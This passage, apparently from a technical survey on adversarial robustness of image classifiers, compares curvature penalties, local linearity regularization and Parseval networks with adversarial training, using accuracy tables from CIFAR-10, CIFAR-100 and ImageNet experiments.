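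The penalty depends only on these few learned constants, so it needs no input gradients. An epoch took about 160 seconds, compared with 100 for ordinary training and about 500 for CURE or adversarial training with three PGD steps. Adding a gradient penalty raised the time to about 350 seconds.

Srinivas and colleagues attacked ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 with PGD under small ℓ2 budgets. The table gives average gradient norms, normalized curvatures and accuracies:

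| Training | Gradient norm | Normalized curvature | Clean | ℓ2 0.05 | ℓ2 0.1 | ℓ2 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.66 | 270.89 | 77.42% | 59.97% | 37.55% | 16.11% |
| Low curvature | 22.04 | 69.50 | 77.16% | 61.17% | 39.72% | 17.66% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.86 | 89.47 | 77.20% | 71.90% | 61.06% | 38.09% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.87 | 25.30 | 77.29% | 72.68% | 63.36% | 42.70% |
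| CURE | 8.86 | 116.31 | 76.48% | 71.39% | 61.28% | 39.04% |
| Adversarial | 7.99 | 63.79 | 76.96% | 72.76% | 64.70% | 44.98% |

Reducing curvature alone gave almost no protection, because a loss that rises in a straight line is still easy to attack if it is steep. The normalized curvature fell by three quarters, but the gradient stayed as steep as before, and accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.2 rose by only 1.6 points. An earlier approach, softplus with weight decay, reached about the same curvature and raised accuracy by 0.1 points.

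Lowering the curvature did help once a gradient penalty had made the loss less steep. The gain over the gradient penalty alone was 0.8 points at a budget of 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.2. Curvature therefore matters more at larger budgets, as the inequality predicts. The combined method stays within 2.3 points of adversarial training over this range and is slightly more accurate on clean images.

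However, these budgets are very small. The largest is two fifths of the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, and the adversarially trained network was trained at only 0.1. The combined method trailed that network by 0.1 points at the smallest budget and 2.3 at the largest, so the results can't be extrapolated to a budget such as 0.5. The combined network is also less robust than the adversarially trained one despite having much lower normalized curvature and only a slightly steeper gradient. Average gradients and curvatures at the test images evidently omit something that matters for robustness.

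The table also casts doubt on how much CURE differs from a gradient penalty. The networks trained with the two methods have the same average gradient norm and nearly the same accuracy at every budget, and the CURE network has higher normalized curvature. In this experiment, CURE seems to have protected the network largely by shrinking its gradients. This weakens the argument of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who concluded from CURE's success that low curvature is the cause of robustness, although their own experiments used a different dataset and much larger perturbations.

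### Curvature research in 2025 and 2026

*The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) defines curvature by how fast a function's derivatives grow from one order to the next. Each derivative of sin(3x) is three times as large as the one before, so its curvature rate, the increase in the logarithm of the derivatives' size per order, is log 3. On MNIST and a two-dimensional toy problem, Poschl compared a penalty based on this rate with sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks weights around which the loss is flat. Accuracy was similar, but the new penalty gave a loss that was flatter in input space and confidence scores that better matched the actual accuracy. These two benefits do not establish robustness to a deliberate attack.

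*Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) concerns penalties on the difference between a model's predicted probabilities before and after a perturbation. When the difference is small, such a penalty is approximately quadratic in the perturbation and is strongest in directions where the probabilities change quickly. Although the analysis is second-order, the quadratic term contains only first derivatives of the probabilities, so in input space these penalties are closer to a Jacobian penalty than to CURE.

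Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, try to lower the input curvature with almost no extra computation. They report that explicit curvature penalties often make training about four times slower. Under idealized assumptions about training close to convergence, they prove that a larger learning rate lowers the expected largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. They want to stabilize attributions, the maps that show which pixels influenced a decision. When attributions are based on input gradients, their stability depends on how fast the gradient changes. The stability of a classifier's answers also depends on how steep the loss is, and the experiments of Srinivas and colleagues suggest that lower curvature would do little to stabilize those answers unless the gradients shrank as well.

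## Penalizing departures from local linearity

CURE covers only one direction per image, so it can miss high curvature elsewhere within the perturbation budget. The local linearity regularizer (LLR) of Qin and colleagues instead searches for the perturbation within the budget where the linear approximation of the loss has the largest error, and penalizes that error.

### The local linearity error

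For a perturbation δ, the gap between the loss and its linear prediction from the clean image is

g(δ) = | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x) |

The local linearity error γ(ε, x) is the largest value of g(δ) for any δ within the budget. If the loss is smooth and the budget is small, g(δ) is about ½|δ·Hδ|, where H is the Hessian at the image, so γ measures the curvature along the worst direction. Unlike H, γ also captures curvature near the edge of the budget.

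The method grew out of the earlier finding that γ is far smaller after adversarial training with four or more PGD steps than with one or two. Qin and colleagues estimated γ with a 50-step search while training WideResNet-28-10s at 8/255, and then ran the multi-targeted attack on the finished networks:

| PGD steps in training | γ, order of magnitude | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
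| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

A gap of 10 is very large for the cross-entropy loss, which reaches 10 only when the model gives the correct class a probability of about 0.00005. Between two and four steps, γ falls a hundredfold and the networks become robust, but further steps add almost nothing. This suggested that penalizing γ might give the same robustness with fewer steps.

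Proposition 4.1 of the paper links γ to robustness. For every perturbation within the budget,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

The proof splits the change in loss into the linear prediction δ·∇ℓ(x) and the error of that prediction. By the triangle inequality, the size of the change is at most the sum of the sizes of these two terms, and the size of the error is at most γ by definition. The proposition is the earlier inequality with γ as the remainder, except that γ also counts places where the loss falls below the linear prediction, which don't help an attacker.

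### The training objective and the search

LLR training minimizes

ℓ(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · |δ\*·∇ℓ(x)|

where δ\* is the perturbation with the largest gap, and λ and μ are weights. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. It computes the loss and the input gradient at the clean images.
2. It moves each image to a random point within the budget. The gap and its slope are both zero at the clean image, so a search that started there would never move.
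3. It takes a few gradient steps that increase the gap, returning to the budget whenever a step leaves it.
4. At the last point, it computes the gap and the gradient term, adds them to the clean loss with their weights, and updates the network once.

The search in step 3 resembles a PGD attack but maximizes a different quantity. PGD follows ∇ℓ(x + δ) to increase the loss. The LLR search follows ∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x), or its negative where the loss is below its linear approximation at x, to increase the error of that approximation.

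LLR therefore keeps an inner optimization, and each of its steps takes about as much computation as an attack step. The final update also needs double backpropagation, because both penalties contain the input gradient. LLR saves computation only if its search is much shorter than the attack it replaces, so it is a partial substitute for adversarial training. On ImageNet at 4/255, Qin and colleagues used two search steps, compared with 30 attack steps for adversarial training. Their best CIFAR-10 results came from longer searches, with 10 steps for a WideResNet-28-8 and 15 for a WideResNet-40-8.

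The gradient term in the objective is weaker than the one in the proposition. Bounding the loss under every attack would require penalizing the gradient term at its worst perturbation, where it equals ε times the dual norm of the gradient. LLR penalizes it only at δ\*. In the earlier two-pixel example, with gradient (3, −1) and ε = 0.1, an attacker can raise the linear part of the loss by 0.4. If the largest gap is at (0.1, 0.1), the LLR gradient term is only 0.2. If the loss is exactly linear, the gap is zero everywhere and δ\* is the random starting point. The objective is therefore not an upper bound on the attacked loss, even when λ and μ are both 1.

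Qin and colleagues tuned the weights. On CIFAR-10, they used 2 for the clean loss, 4 for γ and 3 for the gradient term. On ImageNet at 4/255, they used 3, 3 and 6, respectively. They raised the budget gradually from zero over the first 15 or 20 epochs, and they used softplus activations because the method requires a smooth loss.

### Whether γ is enough on its own

Like CURE, a penalty on γ already limits the gradient to some extent. Qin and colleagues derive a specific limit from the shape of the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a perturbation changes the score of each class i by Δᵢ, and treat the scores as linear in the input. To first order, the loss changes by the average of the Δᵢ, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the change Δ_y for the correct class. The second-order change is half the variance of the Δᵢ under the same probabilities. The correct class alone contributes p_y times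 the squared first-order change to that variance, so

(δ·∇ℓ)² ≤ variance / p_y ≤ 2γ / p_y

The second inequality omits the error of the quadratic approximation, which the paper keeps as an extra term in its proof. For a correct-class probability of 0.9 and γ = 0.02, the gradient term can be at most 0.21. This limit is proportional to the square root of γ, so halving it requires reducing γ to a quarter of its value.

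The experiments agree that γ does most of the work, but not all of it:

| Network and budget | Penalty | Clean | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-8, 8/255 | γ only | 84.75% | 50.42% | 49.38% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-8, 8/255 | Both terms | 86.83% | 52.99% | 51.13% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152, 4/255 | γ only | 71.40% | 41.30% | not tested |
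| ImageNet, ResNet-152, 4/255 | Both terms | 72.70% | 47.00% | not tested |

Adding the gradient term raises robust accuracy by 1.75 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 points on ImageNet, and also raises clean accuracy. The larger gain on ImageNet has two possible explanations, which the paper doesn't test. According to the inequality, the gradient term accounts for more of the damage when the perturbation budget is smaller, as it is on ImageNet. The limit above is also looser when the model gives the correct class a low probability, which is more likely with 1,000 classes.

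### Training with one or two steps

To compare short searches with short attacks, Qin and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-8s on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with only one or two inner steps. The LLR versions used γ alone:

| Training | Inner steps | Clean | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1 | 88.45% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 76.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
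| γ only | 1 | 93.03% | 1.80% | 1.60% |
| γ only | 2 | 90.46% | 46.47% | 44.50% |

With two steps, adversarial training fails completely, while LLR gives substantial robustness. A bend in the loss surface that misdirects a weak attack lowers the adversarial training loss, but it raises the LLR loss whenever the search finds it. A single step evidently finds too few bends. On test images, γ was about as small for the two-step LLR network as for a network adversarially trained with 20 steps.

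The network in the ablation, which presumably used the standard ten search steps, kept 49.38% accuracy under attack with the same γ penalty, nearly 5 points more than with two steps. But its clean accuracy was 5.7 points lower, so the longer search partly trades clean accuracy for robustness.

### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

The main comparison used a WideResNet-40-8 with softplus activations, which Qin and colleagues trained with each method on the same learning-rate schedule. It includes TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that minimizes the clean loss plus the difference between the model's predictions on clean and attacked images:

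| Training | Clean | Weak attack (FGSM-20) | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

The untargeted attack is designed to raise the highest wrong score above the correct one, and may switch between wrong classes as it runs. It uses 200 steps and 20 random restarts. The multi-targeted attack uses 20 restarts for each of the nine wrong classes. Adversarial training is 0.3 points more accurate than LLR under the untargeted attack but 3 points less accurate under the multi-targeted one. The multi-targeted attack is stronger and so gives a closer estimate of true robustness, which makes LLR the better method on this network. LLR also has slightly higher clean accuracy. On the smaller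 WideResNet-28-8, LLR is 2.3 points more accurate than adversarial training under the multi-targeted attack.

These results count against the claim that substitutes match adversarial training only at small budgets. But LLR achieved them using an inner loop as long as the one in ordinary adversarial training.

### Why the ranking changes with the attack

An untargeted attack can move toward a class that cannot overtake the correct one and miss a class that can. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) explain this in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* with examples like the following. The attacker may change a single input value by up to 1 in either direction. At the clean input, class A trails the correct class by 1 and class B trails it by 2.5. Raising the value narrows A's gap by 0.8 per unit, and lowering it narrows B's gap by 3 per unit. At +1, A still trails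 by 0.2, but at −1, B leads by 0.5 and the model is wrong. An untargeted attack that starts at the clean input moves toward A, because A is closer, and fails. From a random start, it fails about seven times in ten, whereas an attack that targets B always succeeds.

Gowal and colleagues prove that if the class scores are linear across the perturbation budget, a multi-targeted attack, which tries every wrong class in turn, always finds the worst perturbation. Each wrong class's lead over the correct one is then a linear function, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. In a million trials with random linear classifiers of three classes, ordinary untargeted PGD with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that an attacker could change, but on only 92.39% of those where just one wrong class was within reach. Robust networks leave few wrong classes within reach, so untargeted attacks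 tend to fail on them. More restarts helped little on real networks. On CIFAR-10, the multi-targeted attack with one restart per class was more effective than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts.

The same example suggests why LLR loses less accuracy under the multi-targeted attack. The cross-entropy loss is 0.37 at the clean input, 0.60 at +1 and 1.03 at −1, so it rises on both sides. The linear prediction at −1 is 0.34, which makes γ about 0.70. LLR penalizes this shape directly, and a loss that is nearly linear across the budget can rise in only one direction. Adversarial training lowers the loss only at the point its own attack reaches. If that attack always moves toward A, training does not lower the loss toward B. This explanation goes beyond what either paper measured. However, Qin and colleagues also attribute LLR's stability to its more linear loss, and they suspect some gradient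 masking in their adversarially trained networks.

LLR also beat adversarial training under DeepFool, 65.87% to 64.29%, which fits this account. DeepFool is weaker than the untargeted attack, but at each step it compares the distances to all the wrong classes. The ranking seems to depend more on whether an attack considers each class than on its overall strength.

However, adversarial training does not typically produce such a large drop. Qin and colleagues' adversarially trained baseline lost 5.5 points between the two attacks, and a version with ReLUs lost the same, so softplus is not the cause. Mądry and colleagues' published network lost only 1.4. Croce and Hein later compared untargeted and targeted versions of Auto-PGD. The targeted version lowered the LLR network's accuracy by a further 2.61 points, compared with 1.75 for Mądry and colleagues' network and 2.29 for a network that Rice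 and colleagues trained on PGD attacks, stopping early to avoid overfitting. By this measure, LLR is no more stable than adversarial training in general, and the reversal in the ranking is partly due to Qin and colleagues' particular baseline.

### The result under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein also ran AutoAttack on the WideResNet-40-8 and measured 52.84% robust accuracy. It was the only one of the 49 models for which they did not find a lower figure than the original paper reported. Qin and colleagues had tested it unusually thoroughly, with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Square Attack, which uses random search, left 60.01% accuracy, while targeted Auto-PGD, which uses gradients, left 52.85%. The gradients therefore led to adversarial inputs more reliably, which is the opposite of what one would expect from gradient masking. In the same test, the two published CURE networks scored 2.6 and 2.9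 points below their reported accuracy, and the better one reached 38.50%.

Croce and Hein confirmed LLR's accuracy with AutoAttack, but not its 3-point lead over adversarial training, because they did not test the adversarially trained network from the same comparison. In their ranking, the early-stopped, adversarially trained network of Rice and colleagues reached 53.42%, slightly above LLR, with 85.34% clean accuracy. That network is much wider than LLR's, so the result doesn't show which method is better, but it does show that adversarial training can reach the same level of robustness.

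### ImageNet at 4/255 and 16/255

On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues used a ResNet-152 and compared LLR with adversarial training and with a denoising network, which is also adversarially trained but has extra blocks that filter its internal features. They trained all three networks for the 4/255 test themselves. For 16/255, they took the two comparison networks from earlier work. The last column gives the share of images for which an attack produced a randomly chosen wrong class, so lower is better:

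| Budget and training | Inner steps | Clean | Untargeted attack | Success rate, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255, adversarial | 30 | 69.20% | 39.70% | 0.50% |
| 4/255, denoising | 30 | 69.70% | 38.90% | 0.40% |
| 4/255, LLR | 2 | 72.70% | 47.00% | 0.40% |
| 16/255, adversarial | 30 | 64.10% | 6.30% | 40.00% |
| 16/255, denoising | 30 | 66.80% | 7.50% | 38.00% |
| 16/255, LLR | 10 | 51.20% | 6.10% | 43.80% |

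At 4/255, LLR leads adversarial training by 7.3 points in robust accuracy and 3.5 points in clean accuracy, with a fifteenth of the inner steps. All the tests used 1,000 images, so each figure near 40% or 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The lead is too large to be due to chance in the choice of images. The strength of the attack remains uncertain. Qin and colleagues left out the multi-targeted attack because looping over 1,000 classes could take several days on 50 GPUs. If ImageNet follows the pattern of CIFAR-10, a stronger attack would widen the lead, but nobody has shown this.

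At 16/255, LLR has no advantage over adversarial training. Its accuracy under the untargeted attack is about the same, random-target attacks succeed 3.8 points more often, and its clean accuracy is 12.9 points lower. The order of the networks under the untargeted attack means little because all of them are below 8%. Gowal and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-152 and a denoising network from the same earlier work at this budget, and the denoising network's advantage disappeared under the multi-targeted attack.

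The random-target column also favours the comparison networks, because their training used attacks with random targets. Even so, the loss in clean accuracy is a serious failure for LLR, and a longer search of ten steps, five times as many as at 4/255, did not prevent it.

The training schedule is also puzzling, because the paper gives 55 epochs of training for this network but says the budget rose from 0 to 16/255 over 90 epochs. If both numbers are correct and the budget rose steadily, training ended at just under 10/255, and the test attacks were much larger than the network had trained for. That might explain the weak robustness, but not the low clean accuracy.

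Qin and colleagues suspect that the perturbation budget is too large. In one example, the attack removed the curb beside the track in a photograph of a bobsled and added faint images to the white background. A person would notice these changes, which conflicts with the usual definition of an adversarial example.

### Later tests of LLR and of linearity

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, tested LLR as a single-step method on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, they obtained:

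| Training | 8/255: clean | 8/255: robust | 16/255: clean | 16/255: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 75.02% | 42.18% | 42.81% | 16.92% |
| CURE | 77.74% | 43.60% | 52.49% | 18.25% |
| Adversarial, PGD-10 | 79.11% | 46.95% | 59.64% | 24.77% |

With so short a search, LLR trails adversarial training by 4.8 points at 8/255 and by 7.9 at 16/255, with lower clean accuracy at both budgets. At 16/255 its clean accuracy also varied widely between runs (standard deviation 9.6 points). But LLR did not collapse at 8/255, unlike the one-step network of Qin and colleagues, which kept only 1.6%. The difference may be due to the gradient term, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues include in their description of LLR and which the collapsed network lacked. CURE, which needs no search, did slightly better than LLR at both budgets. The advantage of searching for the worst departure from linearity therefore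 seems to depend on taking more than one step.

Since then, researchers have mostly used linearity penalties to stabilize single-step adversarial training. *SORA* (2026), for example, includes the penalty of Abad Rocamora and colleagues as a baseline in its tests of fast adversarial training, and warns that too large a coefficient on the penalty can make the network's weights overflow numerically.

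Methods that don't measure linearity can also increase it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used Abad Rocamora and colleagues' definition to measure the departure from linearity between random points near 10,000 ImageNet validation images. Their gradient penalty and adversarial training each reduced it by about two orders of magnitude compared with ordinary training. The adversarially trained network had the lowest average, 0.0000082 compared with 0.00355 for the ordinary one, and was the most robust.

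Smoothness predicts robustness less reliably among networks that are already robust. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tracked the loss of two adversarially trained networks over 20 PGD steps at a budget of 0.1. The loss rose slowly and almost identically in both, and the final average losses differed by only 0.052, yet one network was clearly more robust. An average over many images can hide the few on which an attack succeeds, and the paper ran PGD from only one random start per image.

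## Parseval networks and orthogonal layers

A limit on the network's Lipschitz constant applies to every input, whereas penalties on the gradient, the curvature or the local linearity error act at or near the training images. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) tried to keep this constant small by controlling only the weights, without computing input gradients or running an attack.

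### How layer norms multiply

A change to the input passes through each layer of the network in turn. If one layer can lengthen a change by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they can lengthen it by at most 6. For a network F with layers f₁ to fₘ,

Lip(F) ≤ Lip(f₁) · Lip(f₂) · … · Lip(fₘ)

where Lip stands for the Lipschitz constant. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a fully connected layer Wx + b is the spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value. The singular values are the factors by which W stretches or shrinks changes along a set of perpendicular directions. A ReLU has a constant of 1, because it never moves two values further apart.

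The bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants, so even constants slightly above 1 compound quickly. For 28 layers, the bound is about 14 if each layer's constant is 1.1 and about 268 million if it is 2.

The product can also be far too high, because one layer may shrink the directions that another stretches. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. The two cancel, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. Computing the exact constant of a network is NP-hard (*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, 2025), so in practice one works with the product and tries to bring it closer to the true constant.

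### What Parseval networks constrain

Cisse and colleagues try to keep the Lipschitz constant of every hidden layer at or below 1, so that the product of these constants can't grow with depth. They treat three kinds of layer differently.

In a fully connected layer, Parseval networks keep the rows of W close to orthonormal, so each row has length close to 1 and is nearly perpendicular to the others. If the rows are exactly orthonormal, WWᵀ = I and every singular value is 1. Such a matrix is a Parseval tight frame, which gives the networks their name. Fixing the length of each row is not enough to keep the spectral norm at 1, because a matrix with 100 identical rows of length 1 has a spectral norm of 10.

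A convolution applies one small weight matrix to every patch of its input, and the patches overlap. With a 3 × 3 kernel, each input value appears in up to nine patches, so the combined patches can have nine times the squared length of the input. Even if the matrix has orthonormal rows, the layer's Lipschitz constant can therefore be as high as 3. Cisse and colleagues divide the layer's output by the square root of the number of times each value is repeated, which here keeps the constant at most 1.

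A residual block adds its input to the output of a few layers. If those layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and the combined constant of the 12 blocks in a WideResNet-28-10 can reach 2¹², or 4,096. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)g(x), whose constant is at most α + (1 − α) = 1. Training adjusts the two weights, and after each update the program replaces them with the nearest non-negative pair that sums to 1. For example, 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.6 and 0.4.

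These constraints limit changes in the ℓ2 norm. For ℓ∞ attacks, the matching norm of W is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Cisse and colleagues describe how to limit this norm but did not try it. An ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1 gives only a weak bound for ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, an attack of size 8/255 could still move the output by up to 1.74 in ℓ2 norm.

### How little one training step corrects

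To keep the rows orthonormal, Cisse and colleagues start from a penalty on the squared difference between WWᵀ and I. Minimizing it fully after every update would be expensive, so they take a single step. For each batch, the program updates the weights on the classification loss as usual, and then changes every hidden layer by

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

The effect is easiest to see on the singular values. If W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V have orthonormal columns, then WWᵀW = UΣ³Vᵀ. The step leaves the directions alone and changes each singular value separately:

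s ← (1 + β)s − βs³

A value of 1 stays at 1, larger values fall, and values between 0 and 1 rise. Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003 for the CIFAR experiments. Starting from s = 2, one step gives 2.0006 − 0.0024 = 1.9982, which removes 0.18% of the excess over 1.

Repeated steps shrink s much further. If nothing else changed the weights, s would fall from 2 to 1.1 in about 2,400 steps (about 6 of the 200 epochs, with batches of 128 images) and to 1.01 in about 6,100 (about 16 epochs). But the classification loss also changes the weights. If it added 0.0001 to a singular value at every step, the correction would balance this only at s ≈ 1.137, and 28 successive layers with that norm would have a bound of roughly 36.

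A larger β would turn the penalty into a true projection. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows that with β = ½ the step is the first-order Björck–Bowie algorithm, a standard way to find a nearby orthogonal matrix. Four steps take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. The iteration diverges from large starting values, so the matrix must first be rescaled to keep every singular value at or below 1. Parseval training takes one such step, about 1,700 times smaller.

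Cisse and colleagues plotted the singular values of two layers in a fully connected CIFAR-10 network after Parseval training and found them tightly concentrated around 1. Ordinary training produced a wide spread of values, and weight decay drove many of them towards zero. Parseval training therefore largely works as intended, even though they applied the Parseval step to only a random 30% of the rows each time to reduce computation. However, the Lipschitz bound depends only on the largest singular value in each layer, which is hard to read from a histogram.

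### The final layer and batch normalization

Cisse and colleagues apply weight decay to the classification layer instead of an orthogonality constraint, so even if every hidden layer had a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, the network's constant would be the spectral norm of its final layer. The cross-entropy loss multiplies this by at most √2. With a final-layer norm of 5, an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 could raise the loss by up to 0.5 × 5 × √2, or about 3.5. Cisse and colleagues don't report the final-layer norm or a bound for any trained network.

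Batch normalization is a more serious gap. It divides each channel by its standard deviation σ over a batch and multiplies the result by a learned factor γ. At test time σ is a fixed running average, and the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest |γ|/σ over the channels. A channel with γ = 1 and σ = 0.1 therefore makes the constant at least 10. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) and *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) both derive this formula, and the first concludes that γ needs a constraint too.

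Batch normalization also cancels the rescaling of convolutions. Dividing a convolution's output by 3 makes σ three times smaller, so the next normalization undoes the division. Cisse and colleagues say that their conventional networks used batch normalization but don't say whether their Parseval networks did. If the Parseval networks did use it, the bound of 1 per layer does not hold.

Limiting the normalization layers to a Lipschitz constant of 1 is a difficult remedy. When Srinivas and colleagues tried it in their low-curvature networks, training tended to diverge or failed to start.

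During training the problem can be worse, because σ depends on the images in the batch. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) that the Lipschitz constant can then grow exponentially with depth, even if every weight matrix is exactly orthogonal and the activations are linear. Their proof compares two almost identical batches, one whose data matrix has linearly dependent rows and one whose rows are only nearly dependent. Over many layers, normalization can amplify the tiny component that only the second batch has until the outputs are far apart. The theorem treats the whole batch as the input, so it does not describe a trained classifier with fixed statistics, whose normalization layers have the finite constants above.

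### Results against one-step attacks

Cisse and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without Parseval regularization. They measured the perturbation by its signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀( ‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂ )

A higher ratio means a smaller perturbation. FGSM changes every value by the same amount ε, so the ratio compares ε with the root-mean-square value of the image. Colour values in CIFAR-10 average about 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, which makes the root mean square about 0.53. At a ratio of 33, ε is 10^(−33/20) = 0.0224 times that, or 3.0/255. But Cisse and colleagues also normalized their images by the mean and standard deviation of the channels. If they computed the ratio afterwards, the root mean square is one standard deviation, and ε is 0.0224 × 0.25, or 1.4/255. The table gives both conversions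 as a range, which is about the same for CIFAR-100:

| Data and training | Clean | SNR 50 | SNR 45 | SNR 40 | SNR 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Size of ε, in units of 1/255* | 0 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.6–1.4 | 1.4–3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, conventional | 95.63% | 90.16% | 85.97% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.28% | 93.03% | 90.40% | 81.76% | 69.10% |
| CIFAR-10, conventional, adversarial | 95.49% | 91.17% | 88.90% | 86.75% | 84.87% |
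| CIFAR-10, Parseval, adversarial | 96.08% | 92.51% | 90.05% | 86.89% | 84.53% |
| CIFAR-100, conventional | 79.70% | 65.76% | 57.27% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.72% | 72.43% | 66.41% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
| CIFAR-100, conventional, adversarial | 79.23% | 67.06% | 62.53% | 56.71% | 51.78% |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval, adversarial | 80.19% | 73.41% | 67.16% | 58.86% | 39.56% |

On CIFAR-10, the Parseval network without adversarial training beats the adversarially trained conventional network by 1.9 points at a ratio of 50 and by 1.5 at 45, but trails it by 5.0 points at 40 and by 15.8 at 33. On CIFAR-100, it leads by 5.4 and 3.9 points at the two higher ratios and trails by 1.3 and 10.6 at the two lower ones. The adversarially trained network therefore takes the lead at a perturbation of about one brightness level. The usual budget of 8/255 corresponds to a ratio between 18 and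 25, far outside the tested range.

Parseval regularization also raised clean accuracy, which adversarial training did not. On SVHN, however, the Parseval network was slightly less accurate than the baseline on clean images and up to about 1 point more accurate on attacked ones. The SVHN table in *Parseval Networks* includes no adversarially trained models.

With orthonormal rows but without weighted averages in the residual blocks, accuracy at a ratio of 33 was 61.38% on CIFAR-10 and 32.99% on CIFAR-100, lower than for the conventional networks. This fits the bound, since ordinary residual sums can still double the Lipschitz constant at every block.

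Cisse and colleagues recommend combining Parseval regularization with adversarial training against larger perturbations. But on CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 33, their combined network scored 39.56%, lower than with either method alone. A network with orthonormal rows but no weighted averages scored 52.60% in the same test, so the averages may interfere with adversarial training.

All these numbers were measured under FGSM attacks, and the adversarial training also used a one-step attack. The training replaced half of each batch with attacked images, with perturbation sizes drawn from a truncated Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, presumably in brightness levels. Cisse and colleagues chose FGSM partly because its perturbations transfer between networks, so an attacker can use them without knowing the model. But FGSM is a poor test of robustness to an attacker who knows the model, because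 a network can withstand FGSM and still fail under PGD.

The experiment may also overstate the robustness of the adversarially trained baseline. That network's CIFAR-10 accuracy falls by less than 2 points when the signal-to-noise ratio drops from 40 to 33, even though the perturbation more than doubles. A truly robust network could behave this way at such small perturbation sizes, but so could one that had only learned to make one-step attacks fail, as often happens in single-step training. The experiment therefore compares an untested defence with a baseline that might itself fail under PGD.

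Independent tests are scarce, and there seems to be no published comparison of Parseval training with PGD training under AutoAttack. In *Laplacian Networks*, Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018) reimplemented Parseval training on an 18-layer residual network, trained ten copies with different random seeds, and confirmed that it raises clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under Gaussian noise, the best results came from combining it with their own regularizer, which limits how quickly the distances between classes change from layer to layer, but random noise is a much weaker test than an attack. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that "deep defense", a regularizer based on adversarial perturbations, outperformed both adversarial and Parseval regularization on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they give no figures.

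### Spectral penalties and normalization

Parseval regularization pulls all the singular values towards 1, although a Lipschitz bound of 1 requires only that the largest not exceed 1. Spectral normalization controls only the largest, by dividing W by an estimate of its spectral norm. A matrix with singular values 2 and 0.5 becomes one with 1 and 0.25, so changes along the second direction shrink to a quarter of their size. After several such layers, the network may have lost most of the differences between classes, and the product of the layers' norms greatly overstates how far its output can move. Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss because they preserve every length.

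The power method is the usual way to estimate the spectral norm of W. It multiplies a random vector by W and Wᵀ in turn until the vector points along the direction that W stretches most. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small. Brau and colleagues therefore prefer methods that approach the norm from above, such as Gram iteration, when the bound has to be reliable.

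The training loss can also penalize the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. LiResNet, a residual network designed for certification, is trained this way, with each block's constant estimated by the power method. Like Parseval regularization, this is a soft penalty, but it acts on the bound for the whole network, and that bound is computed after training instead of being assumed to be 1.

### Margin divided by the Lipschitz constant

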